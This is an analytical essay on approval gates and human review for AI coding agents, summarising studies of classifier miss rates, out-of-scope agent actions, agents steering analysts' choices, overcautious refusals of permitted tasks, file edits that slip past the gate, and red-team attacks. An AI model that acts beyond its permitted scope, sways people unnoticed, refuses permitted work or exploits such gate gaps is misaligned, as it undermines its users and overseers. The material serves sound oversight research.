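The case for human review is stronger for code changes, because a reviewer can read the whole change and often knows the project. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on past code changes with known bugs. Human reviewers had caught some of these bugs before the changes were merged into the shared codebase, and people found the others only afterwards.

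On open-source projects, the best AI reviewer, allowed up to five comments per change, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in time and 64.2% of those found later. As the only reviewer, it would have missed about one in five of the bugs that people caught in time. In Anthropic's command study, 6 of the testers' 143 catches, or about one in 24, would have been missed without them.

The 64.2% result supports adding AI review, because the AI would have found many bugs that escaped whatever checks the changes received at the time. The benchmark can't be used to calculate the human catch rate, because Yang and colleagues sampled the two kinds of bug separately.

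AI reviewers did worse on large or mixed changes and on bugs that require knowledge of distant parts of the code. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where a reviewer more often needs to know the project. It makes sense to keep human reviewers in these cases, but their advantage may not last. The best AI score across all the open-source bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

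### When the reviewer follows the AI

Combining a person and an AI doesn't necessarily capture the strengths of both. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestions too much weight, can affect what reviewers look for as well as what they approve. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

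The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers is a small group, but the result suggests that AI advice may not help the best reviewers.

Experts can also trust AI too little. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) describes a research team's finding that an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions didn't improve their average performance. Doctors often overrode the tool's high-confidence predictions.

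Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which people seemed to supervise language models successfully. They suggest that people gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This works while people know things the model doesn't. As models improve, people know fewer such things and increasingly approve answers they can't check.

Many decisions have no single right answer, so a catch rate can't measure how much a reviewer contributes to them. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory programme. They made four analytical choices, each between two defensible options. One choice, described in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit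 of operating cost. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

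The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. However, the options assigned for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who approves only the final recommendation may therefore be approving choices the agent made much earlier.

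*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. Following a defensible suggestion also isn't an error. In the study, the agent was instructed to argue for one side, and the analysts worked on a single invented task in a field that was new to them.

KIberblick reports that the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs when it was not assigned a side. Two analysts who consulted it could agree because they had heard the same arguments, so a company would be wrong to count their signatures as two independent checks. Here too, it would help if each reviewer recorded a view before consulting the AI.

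### Which reviews the evidence counts against

The evidence is strongest against asking users to approve one raw command after another while they are trying to finish something else. A company that replaces these prompts with a good classifier probably loses very little protection. Developers who read every command carefully are an exception, and Anthropic's study doesn't measure how well they do.

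There is also fairly strong evidence that a reviewer's signature should not be treated as an independent check when the agent has already shaped the analysis. The evidence against human review is much weaker for large code changes and for software that depends on unwritten knowledge about a company. People who review only occasionally may also get worse at it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on practitioners' published views, describes how less thorough review weakens the skills that later reviews depend on.

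None of these experiments tested a person who had time to investigate, authority to refuse and information the software lacked. A caseworker who phones a claimant does a different job from a tester who clicks through prompts, so the 13.6% figure is almost no evidence of how well people review benefit or loan decisions.

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways to do this: setting the agent's task and permissions beforehand, watching it work, and auditing what it did. Each has limits. An audit, for example, comes after any damage has been done.

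The software developer Simon Willison responded to Anthropic's results the day after it published them. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks hidden in web pages and files, and doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from running a malicious package that a project's instructions tell it to fetch. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage from commands like the 110 that neither the testers nor auto mode stopped.

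## Whether the gate knows what was permitted and what will happen

A gate can approve a bad command because its model judges poorly or because the model never received the facts it needed. A better model would help only with poor judgment. The missing facts are most often what the user permitted and what the command will do.

### A test built from ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to an agent that looks after computer systems. The set has 32 versions of each of four tasks: deleting old Git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services, and deleting stored files left over from experiments. One of the clearest requests is to "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while one of the vaguest mentions only that a stale job "could use attention". Some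 versions give a range of ticket numbers instead of naming a job, and half involve a production system.

For every request, a reference answer lists the targets that the agent may change. An action on anything else, such as cancelling a colleague's job with a similar number, is out of scope. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 were out of scope. Auto mode approved 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%.

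| | Out of scope: approved | Out of scope: blocked | In scope: approved | In scope: blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| All actions | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

Auto mode doesn't check edits to files in the project folder. In this test, the folder contained files recording the system's state, including a list of the stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it removed the object from the list instead. All 51 out-of-scope edits went through, although the agent wasn't trying to evade the gate.

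Most real storage services don't keep their contents in an editable project file, so the test probably exaggerates this gap. But many companies keep server settings in project files and apply them automatically, so an edit can change a live system. Those companies should require a check on such edits.

The results for the checked actions are more worrying. The classifier blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions and 32% of the in-scope ones, so blocking three in ten at random would have worked about as well. Auto mode was stricter on production tasks than on lower-impact ones, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate was 75% instead of 88%, but its false-block rate was 35% instead of 9%.

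Ji and colleagues tested one agent model on simulated systems, using the April 2026 version of auto mode. Another model labelled the actions, and a human annotator agreed with 44 of 50 sampled labels. The requests are deliberately ambiguous, so 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary use. Anthropic's figure for real overeager actions was 17%.

Agents tend to guess when a request is ambiguous. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave 2,208 requests to five combinations of agent and model, with approval prompts switched off. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Vagueness about the target caused most of the wrong-target errors. Wording that pointed to a shared or production system barely made the agents more cautious.

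### When nobody has stated the rule

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the AmPermBench requests through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and through Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, which has a similar gate.

Claude Code's gate approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each gate reviewed only its own agent's actions. Codex was also set to review commands inside its sandbox, which it normally allows without review. As in the earlier test, the gates barely distinguished between in-scope and out-of-scope actions. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of in-scope actions than of out-of-scope ones, but the difference between the two shares wasn't statistically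 significant for any of the three products.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each of the 143 out-of-scope actions had broken. For 132 of them, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of the agent's earlier commands. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed it to delete only that user's own files, but that limit wasn't in the request. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the gate approved it.

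Ji and colleagues say their reference answers mechanically apply the wording of each request. That seems inaccurate given the count of 132, so the high miss rates partly reflect unstated rules. The approvals were still mistakes in practice, since a careful person would ask before deleting a colleague's files. This is a reason to give gates a third answer, as Kiro does, so they can ask the user when the scope is unclear.

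### Stronger models, more context or clearer rules

Yang and colleagues tested what would help by resubmitting the recorded actions to the gates, without executing them, and changing one thing at a time.

Stronger models from the same vendors didn't help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer whenever the gate prompted it for a reasoned decision. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 legitimate actions from another test, switching to Opus 5.5 increased false blocks from 23 to 134.

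More context didn't help much either. In a common test with nine models, the gates missed 58% of out-of-scope actions when they were given only the request and the agent's commands. They missed 62% when they were also given the results of earlier commands, and 59% when each target's current details, such as its owner, were added, but false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The fact that a file belongs to someone else is a reason to block its deletion only if the agent isn't allowed to delete other people's files.

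Finally, Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to each request. One rule allowed the agent to delete only development files that belonged to the user Alex and to the login component. The next table compares the gates' decisions on the same actions with and without the rules.

| Gate | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, rules stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, rules stated |
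|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original-request figures differ a little from the live results because the models don't always give the same answer. The Codex figure is a range because its out-of-scope actions went through two runs with the rules stated.

Both error rates fell in all three products, although the fall in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. Making a gate stricter would reduce wrong approvals but increase false blocks, so these gates must have become better at telling good actions from bad ones. The models stayed the same, which is strong evidence that most of these wrong approvals came from missing information.

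Once the rules were stated, context became useful too. In the common test, the rules alone reduced the miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding the results of earlier commands reduced it to 2%, and adding the targets' details reduced it to 1%. Context helped most with job cancellations, because a cancellation command contains only the job's identifier. The gates missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they had the rules but no earlier results, and 4% when they had both.

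This is difficult for Anthropic because it keeps tool results out of its classifier's input for security reasons. As a compromise, the gate's own software could look up who owns a job and give the classifier only that fact. Claude Code already does something similar when it checks whether a codebase is public.

Clear rules also changed what the agents proposed. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the rules stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 Claude Code tasks, 54 Codex tasks and 24 Qwen Code tasks had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

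For a company, this may be the more valuable effect, because fewer bad proposals reach the gate in the first place.

### Permission as a separate condition

Some out-of-scope actions passed even when the rules were stated, and Codex's ratings help explain why. Its gate gives each action two ratings, one for how well the user has authorised it and one for how risky it is. The table shows these ratings and the gate's decisions for the 84 out-of-scope actions in the second run with rules.

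| Codex's ratings | Approved | Blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Authorised | 6 | 0 |
| Poorly authorised, medium risk | 16 | 14 |
| Poorly authorised, high risk | 0 | 46 |
| No authorisation rating, high risk | 0 | 2 |

Codex correctly rated 76 of the actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. These 16 approvals make up most of the 22 misses in that run, so most of the misses came from how the gate used a correct rating.

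OpenAI's policy may be partly responsible, because it requires sufficient authorisation only for high-risk actions. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A model following this policy could reasonably approve a medium-risk action that the user hadn't authorised. The model didn't do so consistently, and blocked 14 of the 30.

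A gate that included authorisation in a weighted score would have the same problem, since a high mark for safety could offset a lack of permission. The gate should instead check permission separately and use the cost rule only for actions that pass:

$$\text{approve only if the action is permitted and } \; prL \le c + d + (1-p)wB.$$

Without the permission check, the cost rule can allow small intrusions. Suppose an agent wants to cancel a job that is equally likely to belong to the user or a colleague. If rerunning the job would cost $50 and the other figures match the earlier worked example, automatic approval is worth $75 on average and review only about $46. The gate would approve the cancellation, even though the colleague never agreed to the risk and would bear any loss.

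If every poor authorisation rating had led to a block, Codex would have missed 6 of the 84 actions (7%) instead of 22 (26%). We don't know how many in-scope actions it would also have blocked, because Yang and colleagues don't give the ratings for those.

Users never list every step they permit, and requiring explicit permission for each one would be very annoying. Someone who asks an agent to run the tests, for example, probably doesn't mind if it installs a missing package. Permission can also come from a standing rule or follow from the task itself, so the gate needs to distinguish actions that are permitted, forbidden or unclear. Low risk is a good reason to approve an unclear action, and high risk is a good reason to ask the user about it. Low risk shouldn't excuse a forbidden action, and all 16 of the forbidden actions that Codex approved broke stated rules.

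Models also make the opposite mistake of refusing permitted actions because they look sensitive. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair made the same request, but the agent had permission in only one. Without information about permissions, the models handled both tasks correctly in 5.8% of pairs. When told who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do, they handled both correctly in 49%.

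A software check that blocked every forbidden call would have raised this only to 63%, because the models failed to carry out 37% of the permitted requests. The reason they gave most often was that the data was sensitive. Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check permissions. This seems right for blocking, because software can look up a user's permissions reliably, but it can't make an overcautious agent complete a permitted task. These models acted as agents rather than as separate gates, so the percentages may not apply to products such as auto mode.

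### Who would write the rules?

The main weakness of the experiment by Yang and colleagues is that they took the rules from the benchmark's own answers, so every rule was complete and correct. The gates had remaining miss rates of 8% to 26% even with these perfect instructions, and they weren't tested with incomplete or mistaken rules. In another study that Yang and colleagues cite, which clarified only which environment the agent should use, agents still chose wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed something.

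Writing the rules may not take much work. Eight statements covered all 128 tasks, because the tasks were variations on four jobs in two environments. A team whose agents do similar work every day could probably manage with a short list. More varied work would need more rules or more questions to the user, and the experiment didn't measure how often those questions would be needed.

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), Beno, whose company sells an approval product, also found that clearer rules reduce both kinds of error. The gate checked each action against 23 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. With one-sentence rules, Jev, the commercial model mentioned earlier, missed 10.7% of violations and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. When each rule also had examples of what it did and didn't cover, Jev missed 1.8% and interrupted 4.8%.

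All 23 models caught more violations with the examples, and 22 of the 23 also did so on a new set of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the examples without seeing the test cases, which makes this a fairer test than using the benchmark's answers. But it worked from the same rulebook as the labellers, so the examples may match the labels better than a company's own rules would.

Ordinary users may not write useful rules. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance mostly chose "ask me" and then approved much of what they were asked about. A company's technical staff would probably have to write the rules instead.

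Even a clear rule against deleting files works only if the gate can identify which actions delete files. Yan had a model sort software tools by their likely consequences, using only their names, descriptions and expected inputs. Simulated bans on each type of action missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because most of the model's mistakes were high-confidence.

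### Running the command first

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". The word "clean" refers to instructions in a project file called the Makefile. Those instructions might delete only the old build files in one project but delete the source code and the project's history in another. The command is identical in both, so a gate that reads only the request and the command has no basis for approving one and blocking the other.

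Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a gate called Caper that runs each command before deciding on it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It records what the command did and reduces the record to a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected files.
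4. A separate model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, then approves or blocks the command.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output. If it blocks, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In the "make clean" example, the report would list the deleted source files, and the gate could compare that list with what the user asked for. Permission still matters, because another user might want those files deleted.

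Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm, such as leaked passwords or lost data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
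|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No approval gate | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper had lower harm rates than all six existing systems tested. The best of those had harm rates of 14.8% on SABER and 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and deciding model. That model came from OpenAI, so the auto mode figures may not match those of Anthropic's own classifier.

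YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and leaves it to undo any damage. On the YoloFS-Ext tasks, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs and nothing in the other 36, of which 33 ended in harm. Information about a command's effects is therefore much more useful to an independent gate that acts before the changes become permanent than to the agent that made them.

### Seeing the effects and predicting them

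Wu and colleagues also varied what the deciding model read, which separates the value of information from the value of judgment.

| What the model read | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented about as much harm as observing them, since the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But a gate that relied on predictions also blocked most of the harmless tools, because the model's predictions left doubts about them that a real run removed.

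The quality of the model still mattered. With a weaker model, observed effects reduced the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The rise could be due to chance, but the weaker model didn't become safer. A company that adopts trial runs still needs a capable model to interpret the results.

Caper is cheap but slow. Running the agent with Caper costs about 1.9 cents per SABER task, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent alone. The model typically takes 3.2 seconds to decide, and the trial run adds about half a second for an approved command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. At about ten decisions per task, the user waits roughly 40 seconds longer. The agent also completed fewer SABER tasks safely with Caper, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without a gate, because it stopped or declined more often.

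### What a trial run can't undo

Restoring a snapshot reverses only changes inside the container. If a command sends an email or cancels a job on a shared cluster, restoring the snapshot won't undo it. Caper switches off the network for this reason, so it can report that a command tried to contact a server but not what the server would have done. Many AmPermBench tasks involve remote systems, so a trial run would reveal little about them. For those tasks, a company would need clear permission rules or a service that can preview a change without making it.

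The snapshot also has to cover everything on the machine that a command can reach, not just the project folder. In a sample of 207 incidents and exploits, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 42% of reports involved harm outside that folder, including damaged system files and leaked passwords.

Caper checks only shell commands and leaves file edits to the agent's existing rules, so it would not catch the 51 out-of-scope edits that got through in AmPermBench. Such edits are easier to catch than out-of-scope shell commands, because a file edit specifies exactly what it will change and the gate can read it.

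A single run can also miss harm that comes later. A malicious tool could detect that it is running in a container and do nothing harmful there, or install something that acts the next day. An attacker could spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues haven't yet tested Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

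## Whether an error rate measured in testing holds in use

A company that adopts clear permission rules or trial runs still has to measure its own gate's error rate, because published figures are a poor guide. In four tests of Claude Code's auto mode, for example, miss rates ranged from 11% to 81%.

| Miss rate | Bad actions approved | 95% interval | What counted as bad | Version tested |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
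| 11% | 116 of 1,053 | 9–13% | A plainly dangerous command placed in a permission prompt | Not stated (August 2026 report) |
| 17% | About 9 of 52 | 9–30% | A real action that an employee refused or somebody flagged later | March 2026 |
| 54% | 13 of 24 | 35–72% | A command outside the permitted scope of an ambiguous request | 2.1.311 |
| 81% | 115 of 142 | 74–87% | The same, but including file edits that skip the classifier | April 2026 |

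Anthropic published the first two figures, Yang and colleagues the 54% and Ji and colleagues the 81%. The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each one. For an observed miss rate $\hat p$ among $n$ bad actions, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, Wilson's formula gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

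Nine misses in 52 are consistent with an underlying miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The 11% and 17% could therefore reflect the same rate, but chance can't explain the gap between 17% and 81%.

Most of that gap comes from the choice of bad actions to test, since a plainly dangerous command is easier to catch than one that breaks an unstated limit. Ji and colleagues attribute their 81% to a different workload and don't claim that it contradicts Anthropic's 17%.

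The fall from 81% to 54% may not be progress, even though both tests used the same 128 requests. The April version's classifier missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it checked, and with only 24 actions in the later test, the difference between 70% and 54% could be chance. The agent had also changed, so the two classifiers judged different actions. Results vary even on identical actions. The later classifier missed 13 of the 24 actions in the live run, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions.

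A gate's miss rate depends on the mix of bad actions proposed to it. Suppose a gate misses 11% of plainly dangerous actions and 54% of ambiguous ones. If one bad action in ten is ambiguous, its overall miss rate is 15%. If half are ambiguous, the rate is about 33%. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate also state how they labelled the actions, which limits the requests contained, and what information the gate had about the targets.

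Vendors can at least check whether an improvement extends beyond the cases they used to make it. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode, and strengthened the classifier against the attacks that worked. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. In this set, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the fixes carry over to new attacks. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

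A perfect score can be weak evidence that the gate works. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the agent models were resisting nearly all the attacks without the gate's help.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A company's own record of what went wrong after a gate starts running is an imperfect replacement for these test figures, because the gate's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come only from people whom judges thought safe enough to release.

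D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the problem at a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved a borrower whom the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but if the officer refused someone the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misstate how accurate and fair a lending model is for all applicants.

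The same gap appears when a company replays old code changes through a new gate. Suppose reviewers approved 9,000 of 10,000 changes, and the gate would approve 8,800 of those plus 400 that the reviewers rejected. Of the 8,800, 44 later caused trouble. If all 400 rejected changes were good, the gate's approved-error rate is 44 in 9,200, or 0.5%. If all 400 were bad, it is 444 in 9,200, or 4.8%. D'Amour explains that the width of such a range is proportional to the share of cases that people rejected and the AI would approve. The lower figure is probably too low, since the reviewers had a reason to reject those changes.

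Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose changes reach reviewers at random, and out of 1,000 changes each, a lenient reviewer approves 950 and a strict one 850. Removing the 100 that the gate ranks as riskiest from the lenient reviewer's approvals leaves 850 changes whose outcomes are known, because they all went ahead. If 6 of them were bad, compared with 10 of the strict reviewer's 850, the gate performs better than the strict reviewer at the same approval rate. The method can't assess a gate that approves a larger share of changes than the most lenient reviewer.

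Releasing some cases at random would supply the missing outcomes directly. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), past data give only a range of answers for certain measures of loss if the decision-maker used information that isn't in the records. An exact answer requires that the recorded information explain which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case have some chance of being observed. A company that chooses some cases to release by lottery meets both conditions.

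### When a low complaint rate is good news

Approved proposals have outcomes, but a company learns about a bad one only if somebody notices the harm. The rate it observes is

$$\text{observed harm rate} = \text{approved-error rate} \times \text{share of errors noticed}.$$

Suppose one team's gate approves 1,000 changes, of which 10 are bad, and the team notices 30% of the bad ones. Another team's gate approves 1,000 changes, of which 4 are bad, and that team notices 75% of them. Both teams record three reverts, even though the first gate approved more than twice as many bad changes. Ending human review can lower the number of reverts without reducing the number of bad changes approved, because fewer people then know the code well enough to spot a fault.

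In *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a Chinese laboratory company reports that its software released over 3.5 million test reports without a complaint from a clinician. That is reassuring about gross errors, but a doctor has little reason to complain about a wrong result that looks plausible. If one report in 10,000 were wrong and doctors complained about one in 500 of the wrong reports, the company would still have about a 50% chance of receiving no complaints.

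Counting blocks doesn't show how accurate a classifier is in use either. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the software company Gusto found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its sessions and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But at Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions already has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto's denials could all be false blocks or all be blocks of dangerous commands, and somebody would have to read a sample of them to tell.

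### How laboratories introduce automatic release

Clinical laboratories use a more careful routine called autoverification. Their software releases patients' test results that pass a series of checks and sends the rest to a person.

At the laboratories Jin and colleagues describe, the software at first only marks each report green or red, and a technician decides whether to issue it. A counter tracks how many green reports technicians issue unchanged, and automatic release starts once it passes a target, such as 3,000. If a technician corrects a green report because a rule was wrong, missing or badly set, the counter returns to zero and automatic release stops.

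If 3,000 reports in a row need no correction, the company can be 95% confident that the correction rate is at most 0.1%, provided it repairs the gate after each failure. If it only restarted the count, a gate with a true correction rate of 0.1% would eventually get 3,000 in a row by luck, after about 19,000 reports on average.

The trial also exposed faults unrelated to judgment. Of 833 rules, 51 failed, and the most common cause was human error, such as a letter in the wrong case that stopped a rule from giving any warning. Similar mistakes can easily occur in an approval gate, and testing the model alone won't find them.

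Technicians see the colour before they decide, so some of the agreement may come from trusting the software. During the trial, an approval gate should run with its decisions hidden from the reviewers.

In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a system at a Beijing hospital, first on 503 simulated cases and then in a five-day trial in which 4,540 results passed its checks. Senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of these and found none that the system should have stopped. With a sample that small, as many as 2% of the results that passed, or about 90, could still have been ones it should have stopped.

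After three months of routine use, Gao and colleagues loosened several limits that had stopped too many harmless results, which raised the share released automatically from 75.2% to 77.8%. The re-evaluation measured that share and the median waiting time, which had fallen from 122 minutes to 89. It left open whether the error rate measured in testing held for the results that only the looser limits let through, roughly 460 of the 17,812 in the last stage. Those results most needed an audit. Meta's move from P25 to P50 left the same question open.

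Laboratory rules are also more predictable than a language model, because the same result gets the same decision every time. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) advises Croatian laboratories to test a limit with values just above it, just below it and exactly on it. A gate that reads free text can't be tested this way, because it has no numeric limit on what it reads.

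### A sequence for an approval gate

Rimac and colleagues want laboratories to fix their criteria before the trial begins and to have a way of stopping automatic release at any moment. An approval gate needs both, and the rest of the laboratory routine carries over with a few additions:

1. Write down the error limit, the size of each sample and the results that will reverse a step.
2. Run the gate silently while people review every proposal. Give the disagreements to a more careful reviewer, along with a random sample of the agreements, since the gate and the first reviewer may have missed the same fault.
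3. Switch on automatic approval for a small random share of the proposals that the gate would approve, perhaps 5%.
4. Audit a random sample of the automatic approvals.
5. Keep another random group of eligible proposals under human review, for comparison.
6. Relax the threshold in steps, and judge each step by the proposals that it newly admits.

If the limit on bad approvals is 1% and the company audits 450 approvals a month, a rule that reverses the step after any bad approval would trigger in about nine months out of ten even if the true rate were only 0.5%. A rule that requires ten or more would rarely trigger while the true rate was within the limit, but it would miss a doubling to 2% in more than half of all months. It seems sensible to use a count for ordinary errors and to stop at once for a serious one. Adams and colleagues report that Meta can pause RADAR for a single use case that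 triggers a safety incident, which is easier to do promptly than shutting down the whole system.

Each step also has to last long enough for faults to appear. Stripe, a payments company, takes about 60 days to learn which payments were fraudulent. If bad changes take that long to surface, two weeks without a reported fault is very weak evidence that the approved changes were sound.

### Auditing risky approvals more often

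In a plain random audit, auditors spend most of their time on approvals that are almost certainly fine. A company can audit riskier approvals more often if it corrects for the uneven sampling by counting each bad approval found as one divided by its chance of being sampled. A bad approval found in a group audited at a rate of 10% therefore counts as ten. The table shows an example month with invented figures.

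| Risk score | Approved | Audit rate | Audited | Bad ones found | Each counts as | Estimated bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 8,000 | 2.5% | 200 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| High | 500 | 20% | 100 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | | 450 | 10 | | 100 |

The estimated approved-error rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Dividing the 10 bad approvals by the 450 audits would give 2.2%, which is too high because risky approvals make up a larger share of the sample than of all approvals.

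The estimate is sensitive to the low-risk row. It would have been 0.6% with no bad approvals there and 1.4% with two. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, and four-fifths of the variance comes from that row. Auditing more high-risk approvals will uncover more faults to repair, but a company that wants an accurate overall rate also has to audit the approvals that look safe. Reweighting can't recover the error rate of a group that the company never audits.

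The audit also gives a miss rate for the company's real traffic, which none of the published figures can provide. If people reviewed the 600 proposals that the gate escalated that month and found 300 bad ones, then adding the 100 bad ones it approved gives a total of about 400. The gate's miss rate was therefore about 25%. Auditors also miss some bad proposals, so both measured rates are probably somewhat low.

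If nobody reviews the blocked cases, the company also needs a sample of those. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about Stripe's fraud detection, describes a model that blocks any payment scoring above 50. A new version did even worse in production than its disappointing validation results had suggested. Manapat attributes this to data that the blocking itself had distorted. The first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked and count each one 20 times. If 4,000 of the payments let through are fraudulent, the model's rule catches about 80,000 frauds.

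Stripe can afford some extra fraud in exchange for that knowledge. But it would be too dangerous to let through 5% of the commands that a gate flags as likely to wipe a database. Instead, a careful reviewer can label a sample of those commands, or the company can run them in an isolated copy of the system.

### The size of a comparison group

Audits estimate how many automatic approvals are bad, but they don't show how many of those human review would have stopped. To measure that, a company has to randomly assign eligible proposals to automatic approval or human review and compare the outcomes.

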